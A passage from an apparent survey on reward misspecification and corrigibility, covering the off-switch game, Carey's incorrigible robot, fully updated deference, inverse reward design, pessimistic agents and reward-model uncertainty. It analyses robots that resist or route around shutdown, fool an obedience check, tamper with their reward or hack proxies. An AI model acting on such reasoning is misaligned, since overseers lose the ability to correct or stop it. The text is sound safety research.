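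Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions by how they rank policies. The distance is 0 if the rankings are the same and 1 if they are opposite, and two unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. An error in β does no harm by this measure, which agrees with Milli and colleagues' result for maximum likelihood. But Skalse and Abate prove that if the robot is even slightly wrong about how much people discount future rewards, the reward function it infers can't be guaranteed to be less than 0.5 from the true one. This holds for the noisily rational model and the other two common models of behaviour. Estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, so some error is almost certain.

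Suppose a woman can walk straight home or stop at a café on the way, and a reward one step later is worth 0.90 as much to her as one now. We can turn any reward function she might have into a second one by adding 900 for reaching the café and subtracting 1,000 for the step after it. To her, the change is worth 900 − 0.90 × 1,000 = 0, so she behaves the same way under both. If the robot assumes a factor of 0.91, it values the change at 900 − 910 = −10, which may be enough to reverse the choice of route. The robot can't tell from her behaviour which reward function she has, but using 0.91 it may choose a different route under each.

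Errors about the physical world have the same effect. In one of their examples, an agent moves around a slippery grid, where a step to the right is equally likely to go straight right or along either diagonal. One reward function might give 1 point for each movement. Another might give −1 for going straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. On slippery ground the two are equivalent, but on dry ground the first favours stepping right and the second penalises it. A robot that wrongly thinks the ground is dry can't tell from the agent's steps which reward function is the true one.

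In all these results, the robot finds a reward function that explains the observed behaviour perfectly. Skalse and Abate's definition ensures this by requiring that the robot never sees behaviour its model can't produce. So neither a low β nor a failed obedience check would reveal the error.

These findings also weaken Hong and Bhatia's reassurance that a more accurate model of behaviour gives a better guarantee. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and Bhatia compared reward functions by their numerical difference, which can be tiny even when the functions rank policies in opposite orders. Hong and Bhatia's proof also assumes that a single reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true in practice.

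However, Skalse and Abate's results describe the worst case. One problematic pair of reward functions is enough to rule out a guarantee of good inferences, even if nearly all other pairs cause no problems, and few people have preferences like the example with 900 points for reaching a café. The results don't show how often bad inferences occur.

One response is to improve the model of behaviour. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an earlier paper by Skalse and Abate, describes adding detail by hand and learning the model from data. But Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that a preference for simple explanations isn't enough to learn both a person's reward function and how they act on it from the same behaviour. Another response is to exclude strange reward functions from the hypothesis space. This could restore some of the guarantees, but Skalse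 and Abate note that the designer must then make sure the space still contains the true reward function.

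## The off switch and a prior that omits the true reward

A robot that overrules orders is less dangerous if its owner can still switch it off, but a capable robot might find a way to prevent this. It usually can't achieve its aim once it's off, so it has a reason to disable the switch even if nobody programmed it to protect itself. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether a robot would leave the switch alone if it was unsure what people wanted.

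### The off-switch game

The robot is considering a single action and has three choices. It can act at once without consulting the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer, telling the human what it plans to do and waiting for her to allow the action or press the switch. Only the human knows what the action is worth to her, but the robot's goal is to get her as much value as possible.

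Suppose the robot thinks the action is equally likely to be worth +4 or −6. Acting at once is worth −1 on average, so switching off, which is worth 0, is better. But a rational human would allow the action if it was worth +4 and press the switch if it was worth −6. Deferring to the human is therefore worth ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = +2 on average, so the robot has a good reason to keep the switch working.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a general formula for how much better deferring is than the robot's best alternative, if the human is rational:

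gain from deferring = the smaller of [P(value > 0) × average value when positive] and [P(value < 0) × average loss when negative]

In the example, this is the smaller of 2 and 3. The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to both a good and a bad outcome.

The result depends on the human's choice carrying information. If the robot treats use of the switch as a random event, deferring is never better than the best alternative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, for example, shouldn't give the child an off switch.

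The off-switch game is a small assistance game, a formal model of a robot helping a person whose goal it doesn't know. Researchers first called assistance games cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL. As Lazarski and Fernández Fisac define it, an assistance game specifies the possible states of the world, the actions open to each player and how those actions change the world. It also specifies a closed list of possible goals, a reward function that depends on the goal, and a prior over the goals. Both players know the prior and share the reward, but only the human knows the true goal. A solution is a pair of strategies with the highest expected reward, which is usually too hard to compute because the robot must plan for every belief it might hold.

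### A catch-all needs a value

If +4 is the only value the robot considers possible for an action, acting at once and deferring to a rational human are both worth 4. Deferring gains nothing, so the robot has no reason to protect the switch. If it expects the human to make even occasional mistakes, it does better by bypassing her. The robot reasons the same way even when the action is really worth −6, which is when the switch is needed most.

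A catch-all can restore the incentive. Suppose it has a probability of 0.05 and the action is worth v if the catch-all is true, while +4 keeps the other 0.95. Acting at once is then worth 3.8 + 0.05 × v. Deferring to a rational human is worth 3.8 + 0.05 × max(v, 0), because she stops the action if v is negative. The difference is:

gain from deferring over acting at once = 0.05 × max(−v, 0)

This is 0.3 if v is −6 and 0 if v is 0 or more. The table also shows what happens if the human makes the wrong choice 10% of the time. Switching off is worth 0 in every row.

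| What the robot thinks the action is worth | Act at once | Defer to a human who never errs | Defer to a human who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4 or −6, equally likely | −1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| +4 for certain | 4 | 4 | 3.6 |
| +4, with a 5% catch-all worth 0 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.42 |
| +4, with a 5% catch-all worth −6 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.39 |
| +4, with a 5% catch-all worth −100 | −1.2 | 3.8 | 2.92 |

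If the catch-all's value v is −6, the robot defers to a perfect human but bypasses one who errs 10% of the time. It would defer to the fallible human only if v were between −684 and about −8.4. Below −684, it would switch itself off, because even a 10% chance that she wrongly allows the action would be too risky. The designer has to choose v without knowing what the missing reward is.

A single average value can also be misleading. Suppose the catch-all covers two equally likely unlisted rewards, under which the action is worth +20 and −20. A rational human would allow the action in the first case and stop it in the second, so deferring gains 0.05 × ½ × 20, or 0.5, even though the average of 0 suggests it gains nothing. The robot therefore needs a range of values for the catch-all, with a probability for each. If it planned only for the worst case, it wouldn't need the probabilities, but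 it would still need a lower limit on v.

In one respect, this catch-all is easier to define than the one Barnard objected to. He wanted to know how probable the data are under "something else". Here the data are whether a person presses the off switch, and she will probably press it if she dislikes what the robot is about to do, whatever her reason.

Making the robot extremely uncertain doesn't solve the problem by itself. In simulations where the robot received a noisy signal of the human's preferences, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. More uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but made it worse at choosing what to propose, especially when it had more actions to choose from.

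### Robots that ignore the switch

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) showed how an error in the robot's reward function can stop the off switch from working. A corrigible system lets people correct it or switch it off. In Carey's game, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on the human's preferences. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, so the robot values the risky action at 2 or 54.

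The faulty robot is still uncertain about the human's preferences, but it expects the risky action to be better than the safe one whichever preferences she has, so no order changes its choice. The robot causes a loss of 50 in 5% of all cases, which is an average loss of 2.5. The human can gain at most 2 in the other cases, so she would do better without the robot. A shutdown command doesn't help, because the robot also expects to gain by carrying on, whichever preferences she has.

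Carey then tried several changes:

| Change | What happens |
|---|---|
| Programmers hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown command | The human can gain 0.9 on average by ordering the safe action, then shutting the robot down if it disobeys |
| The same, but the robot can avoid the situation where the command works | The faulty robot avoids it, and the average is negative again |
| The robot gets a large reward for shutting down | It shuts down even when its reward function is correct, so the human gains nothing |
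| The robot gets the same reward for shutting down as it expects from carrying on | The faulty robot accepts shutdown if avoiding the command has a small cost, but avoids it if doing so brings a small gain |

The robot might make that small gain by reusing the switch's hardware for something else. Carey chose the numbers to make his point, so they don't show how common such failures would be. He notes that a wrong prior would cause the same problem, and that errors in how the robot discounts future rewards could cause similar ones.

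He also found a gap in Milli and colleagues' obedience check, which lets a robot act on its own estimate only if its model could account for the human's early orders. Suppose the robot records a good action and a bad one as the same action. Whenever the human orders the good action, the robot's prediction seems correct, so it passes the check. It then performs the bad action every time. If the good action was shutting down, the robot will ignore shutdown orders permanently.

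Carey argues that an off switch is for cases where every other safeguard has failed, so it shouldn't depend on a correct prior. He proposes a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify rigorously, and sets three requirements:

1. The module can override the robot's actions when someone gives a shutdown command.
2. The robot has no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module.
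3. The robot has a small incentive to keep the module.

A system should meet these requirements even if its reward function, prior or list of available actions is wrong. Carey thinks such a system is feasible within the CIRL framework, but he doesn't build one. The hard-coded command in his game meets the first requirement but fails the second as soon as the robot finds a way around it.

### Fully updated deference

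Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI alignment, raised a different objection in Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*. If an AI defers only because it is uncertain, it will stop deferring once it has learned enough. It may resist shutdown before then, because it can foresee that it will learn.

In Arbital's example, an AI thinks that one of three utility functions is correct and starts to pursue the first. When its programmers walk toward the off switch, it concludes that the first is wrong and gives the other two a probability of 50% each. Suppose it would score 10 by pursuing the correct function and 0 by pursuing the wrong one, so picking one at random would score 5 on average. A compromise would score 6 under both. The programmers are less capable than the AI, but they know which function is correct and would score 8 on their own. Shutting down is therefore better than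 pursuing the compromise.

However, the AI can also avoid shutdown, study people until it knows which utility function is correct, then pursue that one and score 10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn from those sources, and then decide whether to act.

Arbital gives two reasons why it doesn't work to give the AI an uncertainty that no observation can resolve. First, the AI has a reason to defer only if it thinks that people's behaviour depends on which utility function is correct, and in that case it can learn by watching them. Second, if it can't learn anything more, it will pursue the average of the remaining utility functions, just as if its designers had given it that average as a fixed goal. In the example, it would pursue the compromise.

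The Astral Codex Ten post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the problem through the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI is unsure only about the colour, so it might welcome advice on that. But under every hypothesis it considers, people want paperclips, so it has no reason to let anyone stop it.

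A defender of assistance games can reply that the paperclip AI has a bad prior. If the prior includes the true utility function, an AI that has learned everything it can will know what people want, and resisting shutdown may then serve them best. Arbital largely accepts this conditional. It says that if designers knew how to specify an uncertainty that reliably led to people's true values, they would have reduced the whole alignment problem to building an AI with that uncertainty. But it says nobody knows how to do this, so people still need to be able to switch the AI off.

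The argument therefore shows that uncertainty can't make up for a missing goal. As the AI learns, it becomes less uncertain about which listed goal is right and defers less, whether or not the true goal was ever on the list. A catch-all would need to keep enough probability after that learning for the AI to continue deferring. Arbital suggests something similar, an AI that expects its own conclusions to be worse than people's even after taking this expectation into account, but gives no formal version of the idea.

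### A minimum probability for every reward function

When asking how bad it would be for an AI to adopt the wrong values, Stuart Armstrong considered a rule that never lets the probability of a plausible reward function fall below a fixed minimum. Two moral theories might each imply that the other's ideal future is a million times worse than its own, although most people would be happy with either future. Armstrong thought that human values could develop in many directions, so an assessment of the AI's choice should always give some weight to each direction.

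One objection comes from bandit problems, in which a gambler must learn which of several slot machines pays best. If the gambler always has a 1% chance of playing a machine that pays 10 less than the best one, the average loss is 0.1 per play. The total reaches 1,000 after 10,000 plays and never stops growing. A system that always gives some weight to a wrong moral theory could likewise keep making mistakes forever.

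The objection is strong if the system chooses actions in proportion to its probabilities. A system that maximises expected reward makes fewer mistakes of this kind. If it is 99% sure that an action is worth +4, and a discredited reward function has the minimum probability of 1%, the system still acts unless that function values the action below −396. But 50 such functions, each with a minimum of 1%, would together have half of the total probability. Armstrong avoids these problems by using the minimum only to judge outcomes, not to guide the AI's decisions, but this also means his version can't make an AI defer.

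The off-switch game shows what could happen if a designer did use a minimum probability to guide decisions. Suppose the minimum for −6 is 5%. The robot defers, and the human allows the action. A rational human would never allow an action worth −6, so Bayes' rule reduces the probability of −6 to zero, but the minimum raises it back to 5%. As long as asking reduces the reward by less than 0.3, the robot will ask again every time the same action comes up. This may be acceptable before an irreversible action, but it would be very annoying in a kitchen.

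The minimum keeps the robot deferring but makes it inconsistent, because the robot expects the human's answer to settle the question and still treats the question as open after getting the answer. The minimum also applies only to the reward functions on the list, so it wouldn't have helped Carey's faulty robot unless the designer had applied it to a catch-all with a suitable value.

### When the robot knows things the human doesn't

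So far, the human has always known what the action was worth. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, let each player see only part of the situation. In one of their examples, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows only whether the code it has obtained is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

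| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always defers, the human can't tell which code it has. Her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which earns 1 on average. They earn 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and defers only when it has modern code, because legacy code does little harm on the wrong version. The assistant bypasses a perfectly rational human even though its prior is correct and it has the same goal as she does.

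Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if the human observes everything relevant that the assistant observes. If the assistant observes everything relevant that the human observes, it never needs to defer. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. In another version of the example, when the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the best assistant always defers. When she sees the full number, the best assistant runs one kind of code without asking, and the average value rises from 1 to 1.33. Allowing the assistant to send a limited number of messages can also reduce deference.

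These results assume a rational human, shared rewards, a single round and no penalty for getting human feedback. Garber and colleagues do not establish how often such cases would arise outside their examples. Bypassing the human is the right choice in the game, but the game's reward may not represent everything she cares about. If it doesn't, an assistant that ran legacy code without asking would give her no chance to object for a reason its model omits.

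### Deference as a separate objective

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the agent five objectives instead of relying on uncertainty to produce deference. In order of priority, they are deferring to the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The agent maximises their weighted sum, with weights far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for a failure to defer.

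Suppose the task reward is always between −6 and +6 and has a weight of 1, so the best and worst results differ by 12. Deferring scores +1 on the first objective, while acting at once or switching itself off scores −1. If we leave out the middle three objectives, any weight above 6 on deference makes deferring the best choice. A robot whose list contains only +4 would still wait for the human, because deference is now a default objective that doesn't depend on the robot's prior.

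Nayebi proves that in a single round such an agent always defers when it can, even if the human makes mistakes or the two have different information. In the file-deletion example, an agent that always deferred silently would earn an average of 1. But the task objective would also give the agent a reason to tell the human which code it had, so she could decide correctly every time and raise the average to 2.

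The human has to supply the judgment that the agent lacks. Nayebi shows that corrigibility doesn't guarantee a good result for her. His proof that she benefits on average assumes that she switches the agent off whenever an action's expected value is lower than that of shutdown, and that shutting down isn't harmful on average. The agent also asks her about every action. Carey had considered a rule that made the agent defer whenever it was indifferent to shutdown, but objected that it would defer so often that there would be little point in giving it autonomy.

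For tasks with many rounds, Nayebi bounds the probability of failure according to how accurately the agent has learned its objectives. The result requires each safety margin to be larger than 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where γ is how much a reward one round later counts compared with one now, and M is the largest possible total reward in a round. The margin for avoiding irreversible effects can't exceed that objective's weight, which is less than a quarter of M. So γ must be below 1/9, which means the agent must give future rewards very little weight. Even then, the bound grows quickly with the number of rounds. If γ is 0.1, the bound for ten rounds is about 1.1 billion times the bound for one, so it is informative only if the learning errors are minuscule.

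Nayebi also considers agents that an attacker has modified. He proves that no program can determine, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate the safety conditions, but checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

### Certainty after one move

As in an assistance game, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot is uncertain about the person's goal, but it treats the person's move as a deliberate signal of that goal. Their proof that one move is enough assumes that every goal has a signal that doesn't reduce the reward and that both players are perfectly rational. The human must also know the robot's prior and anticipate how a simpler robot would respond to each move. The algorithm checks whether every listed goal has its own signal that doesn't reduce the reward. If not, it reports failure, and a designer could use that report to trigger a default action.

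The check can't reveal that a goal is missing from the list. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building example leaves out moves that suit neither listed shape, such as putting a block far from the others. They write that a robot that saw such a move would typically lose confidence and choose not to act, as Bobu and colleagues' robot arms do. But someone who wants an unlisted shape might begin with a move that also suits a listed one. If they put a block at the side, a robot with equal priors that takes the move at face value would be 67% sure they want the first shape, while one that treats it as a deliberate signal would be certain.

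## Cautious planning where the stated reward gives no guidance

In the off-switch game, a robot that is unsure what an action is worth can gain by waiting for a person who knows. But often nobody is watching, and the robot has only the reward function its designer wrote. That function assigns a number to every situation, including those the designer never thought about, where the number may be no guide to what the designer wants.

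*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, an engineer building a robot that drives to a target. She expects it to encounter grass and dirt paths, so she trains a detector to recognise them and writes a reward function that favours reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot then comes across lava, which the detector was not trained to recognise. The detector classifies the lava more or less arbitrarily, so the reward for driving over it is arbitrary too, and the robot may drive into it.

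### The written reward as evidence

Alice's robot fails because it treats her reward function as the definition of what she wants. Inverse reward design, or IRD, treats it as evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the written function the proxy. They assume that designers tend to write proxies that lead to good behaviour, by their true standards, in the situations they have in mind:

P(proxy | true reward) is proportional to exp(β × average true reward of the behaviour that the proxy produces in training)

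This is the noisily rational model with the possible proxies as Alice's actions, and a high β means she is good at choosing among them. Bayes' rule turns the likelihood into a posterior over true reward functions.

Suppose Alice's training world has one route along dirt and another over grass, and she can write a proxy that favours either. The route she truly prefers is worth 1 to her, the other is worth 0, and β is 3. She then writes the right proxy 95% of the time. The robot also considers two possibilities for lava, either that she doesn't mind it or that she wants the robot to avoid it. If all four combinations start at 25% and her proxy favours dirt, the posterior is:

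| What Alice truly wants | Posterior |
|---|---|
| Dirt rather than grass, and lava doesn't matter | 47.6% |
| Dirt rather than grass, and no driving on lava | 47.6% |
| Grass rather than dirt, and lava doesn't matter | 2.4% |
| Grass rather than dirt, and no driving on lava | 2.4% |

The proxy almost settles what she thinks of dirt and grass. It gives no evidence about lava, because her opinion of lava doesn't affect how good any route is in a world without it. This would be true even if her proxy included a number for lava.

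IRD can therefore catch an error that a test of fit would miss. Bobu and colleagues' robot arms revert to their prior when a person's behaviour fits no listed goal, but Alice's proxy fits "lava doesn't matter" well. An IRD robot keeps its prior about lava because its inference accounts for what she had in mind when she wrote the proxy.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes the robot already has that knowledge. The robot knows the proxy, the set of proxies the designer could have chosen, and how a robot would plan with each of them. A mistake in any of these can mislead the robot, much as a wrong belief about what the shopper had seen did in the peanut example. If Alice never considered lava but the robot believes she did, it will treat an arbitrary number as her deliberate choice.

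### Averaging and the worst case

A posterior over reward functions doesn't tell the robot what to do. Suppose a strip of unfamiliar ground lies between the robot and its target, and three reward functions are equally probable:

| Action | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Reward 3 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the strip | 10 | 8 | −3 | 5 | −3 |
| Go round it | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

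A robot that maximises the average reward over the posterior crosses the strip. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues object that averaging ignores the uncertainty they have calculated, because the robot plans as if it were certain of the average reward function. They instead use a risk-averse planner, which samples reward functions from the posterior and chooses the path with the best worst-case reward across the sample. With this planner, the robot goes round the strip.

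Averaging is the better rule if the probabilities and values are right, since crossing gains 1 on average. It also avoids serious dangers as long as the numbers reflect them. If reward 3 gave crossing −3,000, an averaging robot would go round too. Planning for the worst case is useful when nobody knows how probable the bad outcome is, but it ignores the probability even when it is known. If reward 3 had a probability of only 1%, a worst-case robot would still go round whenever reward 3 was in its sample. A sample of 10 functions would include it about 10% of the time and a sample of 1,000 almost always, so the robot's caution would depend on the sample size.

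The planner can compute the worst case once for a whole path or separately at each step. Suppose a path crosses one square of lava and one of ice. One reward function values them at −10 and +5, and another at +5 and −10. The whole path is worth −5 under either function, but taking the worst value at each step gives −20. Given a detour worth −8, the planner would therefore keep to the path under the first method and take the detour under the second.

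In a preliminary comparison, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the step-by-step version substantially more robust. They suspect this is because they used a limited sample of reward functions. When the planner uses a single worst case for the whole path, one sampled function has to capture the danger of every kind of ground at once.

### Why the worst case needs a fixed reference point

Adding the same amount to a reward function's value for every action doesn't change which action it favours. Here is the earlier table with 20 added to both values in the column for reward 3:

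| Action | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Reward 3 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the strip | 10 | 8 | 17 | 11.7 | 8 |
| Go round it | 4 | 4 | 24 | 10.7 | 4 |

Going round still scores 7 higher than crossing under reward 3, and the averages still differ by 1. But the worst-case planner now crosses the strip, even though the better route under each of the three functions is the same as before. This happens because the planner compares raw numbers from different reward functions, and the zero point of each is usually arbitrary.

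The remedy is to choose one option as the reference point and set its value to 0 under every function. If going round is the reference, crossing is worth +6, +4 and −7 in both tables, and the planner goes round. If crossing is the reference, going round is worth −6, −4 and +7, and the planner crosses. A worst-case planner abandons the reference only for an option that is better under every function it considers, so choosing the reference point amounts to choosing a default action.

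Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several reference points for scoring paths. If the robot's starting position is worth 0, the robot tends to stay there when it is very unsure. If the reference point is the average features of its behaviour in training, it looks for a path that resembles that behaviour. They also tried scoring each path against all the other paths available under the same reward function. Using the training behaviour worked best, which they attributed to the test worlds being similar enough to the training world that a familiar sort of path was usually available. They expect the best reference point to vary with the situation. A follow-up, *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), describes comparison with reference features as another way to plan cautiously.

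### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested IRD in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The training world was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test worlds were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The researchers counted how often the robot drove onto lava.

In the simplest version, the robot had a feature for each kind of ground, including lava. The robot that used IRD and cautious planning entered lava less often than one that followed the proxy literally. Another version tested reward hacking, which means scoring well on the written reward in a way the designer didn't intend. The robot had two sensors whose readings always matched in training, but in the test one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. Relying on either sensor would have worked equally well in training, so the IRD robot headed for a target that registered as one on both sensors.

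The harder versions had no feature for lava. The robot received 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a different distribution for each kind of ground. Alice's intended values were 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and the researchers fitted a linear proxy to 1,000 examples of those three. The IRD robot still avoided lava, about as well as in the simple versions. Alice's choice of proxy was as consistent with reward functions that penalised lava's unusual numbers as with the proxy itself, so the cautious planner took those functions into account.

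Every method did worse when the proxy used the output of a terrain classifier instead of the 50 numbers. The classifier had a good chance of mistaking at least one lava square for the target. It also made inference harder, because the robot reasoned about squares already sorted into familiar kinds.

These results show that the method can work when the designer behaves as the likelihood assumes. No human designers took part, and in the simple versions the researchers picked the proxies at random. They note that their model of the designer's mistakes is simple and leaves out systematic bias.

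### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

IRD assumes that the robot knows how the world works and doubts only the reward function. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that doubts both. Its hypotheses are world models, each of which predicts what the agent will observe, and how much reward it will receive, after any sequence of actions. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The agent also has a mentor, who may be a human or a policy known to be safe. At each step, the agent does the following:

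1. It ranks the world models by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until together they exceed a chosen share, such as 95%.
2. It finds the policy with the highest expected reward under the worst of the models it has kept.
3. It draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and calculates how well the mentor would do.
4. It lets the mentor choose the action if the mentor's value beats its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is 0.

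Cohen and Hutter call the chosen share β, but it is unrelated to the β in the noisily rational model, so "coverage" is a clearer name here.

Suppose the agent gives three world models probabilities of 70%, 26% and 4%. A new method for a task is worth 0.9, 0.8 and 0 under them, and the usual method is worth 0.6 under all three. With a coverage of 95%, the agent considers only the first two models, so the new method's worst case is 0.8 and the agent prefers it. With a coverage of 99%, the agent also considers the third model, so the new method's worst case is 0 and the agent prefers the usual method. If it then estimates that the mentor would achieve 0.75, and the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, it hands over to the mentor with a probability of 7.5%.

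Every model predicts the same reward signal on the same scale, so the problem of the arbitrary zero doesn't arise.

### What Cohen and Hutter prove

Two of the theorems show that, in the long run, the agent's own policy does at least as well as the mentor's, with probability 1, and that the probability of handing over falls to 0. The agent can also do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth ½. However high the coverage, the agent ends up choosing the better action more than half the time.

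The main safety theorem is about events that have never happened before. It doesn't require the designer to describe the event or to recognise it. For any such event, imagine a gloomy copy of the true world model, which makes the same predictions until the event happens and then predicts a reward of 0 forever. If the agent keeps this copy among its models, any plan that would cause the event has a worst-case value of 0. The agent therefore chooses another plan, or hands over to the mentor if every plan is worth 0. Cohen and Hutter's bound can be written as:

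P(the agent never causes the event for the first time) ≥ 1 − (1 − coverage) ÷ prior of the gloomy copy

The coverage may have to be extremely high. If the copy's prior is one in a million, a coverage of 95% guarantees nothing, because the right-hand side is far below zero. A 99% guarantee needs a coverage of 99.999999%. Cohen and Hutter reply that the mentor could act alone at first, so that the agent starts with much more confidence in the true model. The gloomy copy also becomes more probable, because it has predicted everything equally well. If the true model reaches 50% and the copy is a thousandth as probable, a coverage of 99.9995% is enough for the same 99% guarantee.

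Ordinary experience can never make the copy less likely relative to the true model. This partly answers Arbital's objection that an uncertain AI stops being careful once it has learned enough, because the agent keeps avoiding unprecedented events even as it asks its mentor less and less. The pessimistic copies serve as a catch-all for harms that nobody has listed. Catch-alls usually lack a definite likelihood and value, but these copies have the same likelihood as the true model and a value of 0.

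Cohen and Hutter also show that, with the same probability, causing an unprecedented event would not help the agent get reward. For instance, if nobody has ever disabled the agent's off switch, the agent would have no incentive to disable it.

All these results assume that the agent's list of world models includes the true one and that its list of mentor models includes the mentor's actual policy. The safety theorem also requires the list of world models to contain every model that a computer can run within certain limits of time and memory, and the event to be detectable within similar limits. The rewards the agent actually receives must stay above some fixed positive number. The performance theorems describe only the long run and give no time for reaching it. The safety theorem doesn't protect against the mentor, who can cause a disaster and so set the precedent for another.

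### Too much caution

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a risk-averse planner would avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava, because both would be equally unfamiliar to Alice's robot. They expect robots will need to use the posterior to decide what to ask the designer. Cohen and Hutter's agent can learn about the gold from its mentor, because picking up gold is no longer unprecedented once the mentor has done it.

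At the start, though, nearly everything is unprecedented. In a forum post also called *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen wrote that a more pessimistic agent would need more observations before it started acting and would be less likely to outperform a human. He was unsure how useful it would be at the level of pessimism needed for safety. It might keep asking its mentor. An emergency might also require an action that neither the mentor nor the agent has ever taken. Cohen and Hutter cite earlier experiments in which planning for the absolute worst case did more harm than good, although their agent is less extreme because it leaves out the least probable models.

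They reply that an agent with a coverage of 99% can still act on any pattern it is more than 99% sure of. They suggest, hesitantly, that people overlook such patterns "very often". If so, a very cautious agent could still improve on a human mentor. The argument is informal, and they have no experiment to support it.

Pessimism may also discourage an agent from tampering with its reward. Suppose an operator rates the agent by typing numbers on a keyboard. One world model predicts that reward is whatever someone types, and another predicts that it reflects the operators' satisfaction. Both fit the agent's experience. An agent that averages over the two models might seize the keyboard to find out which is right, but a pessimistic agent would see that doing so is worth little under the second model. Cohen and Hutter present this as a plausible motivation for pessimism but say they haven't settled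 the matter.

### Missing hypotheses and computational cost

Planning for the worst case protects a robot only against the possibilities it considers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say IRD can't be expected to work unless the prior gives some weight to a good approximation of the true reward function. They suggest that IRD would probably fail if the robot described the ground by its colour.

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the amounts of red, green and blue. The target is yellow, which is red and green at full strength, and grass is green at half strength. If the target is worth 1 and grass is worth −0.2, green at full strength is worth −0.4, so red at full strength must be worth 1.4. Every reward function that values the target and grass correctly therefore values pure red lava at 1.4, more than the target. Lava's worst-case value is also 1.4, so the robot drives into it without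 any sign of uncertainty.

Cohen and Hutter's agent avoids this by considering an enormous range of models, and its main drawback is the amount of computation this takes. They offer no practical algorithm for a powerful agent, because the calculation is feasible only when the list of models is very simple. IRD also has to solve a planning problem for every proxy Alice might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduce the work by considering only a sample of proxies, or by treating her proxy as a set of β demonstrations of good behaviour in the training world and applying ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

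Both designs therefore depend on good approximations. In his doctoral thesis, Cohen (2023) developed a faster form of Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. He reports that it significantly outperformed earlier methods of similar speed on standard prediction tests, and argues that pessimism based on such estimates is a viable path to safe agents. However, better uncertainty estimates don't add a hypothesis that the agent is missing.

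### Pessimism about reward models for language models

Developers of language models face a version of Alice's problem. They train a reward model on people's judgements of answers, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The scores are least reliable for answers unlike the ones people judged, and training can push the language model toward these unfamiliar answers. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) attributes such failures especially to limited data and to randomness in training. It proposes estimating the reward's uncertainty, either with several reward models or by prompting a language model, and taking that uncertainty into account when training the language model.

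A group of reward models, called an ensemble, is a small sample of possible reward functions. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes three ways to combine their scores: take the average, take the lowest, or take the average and subtract a multiple of the variance, which measures how much the scores differ. Suppose three reward models give one answer 10, 8 and −3 and another answer 4, 4 and 4, as in the first table about the strip. The first answer has the higher average, 5 to 4, but the lower minimum. Its variance is about 32.7, so subtracting 0.1 times the variance reduces its score to about 1.7, while the second answer's score stays at 4.

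*A Unifying Lens* argues that developers should replace the single score with a probability distribution over scores, from which they can calculate one effective reward to use in training. One of its two routes to that reward is distributionally robust optimisation, which considers how low the average could be if the distribution were somewhat wrong. With a penalty for departing from the estimated distribution, the usual result of this method is:

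effective reward = −k × ln(average of exp(−score ÷ k))

A large k penalises departures heavily and keeps the result close to the average, while a small k brings it close to the lowest score. For the answer with scores of 10, 8 and −3, the effective reward is 4.8 when k is 100, 3.3 when k is 10, and −1.9 when k is 1. The other answer stays at 4, so the choice changes at some k between 10 and 100. Averaging and the worst case are two ends of a scale, and someone has to choose a point on it by setting k.

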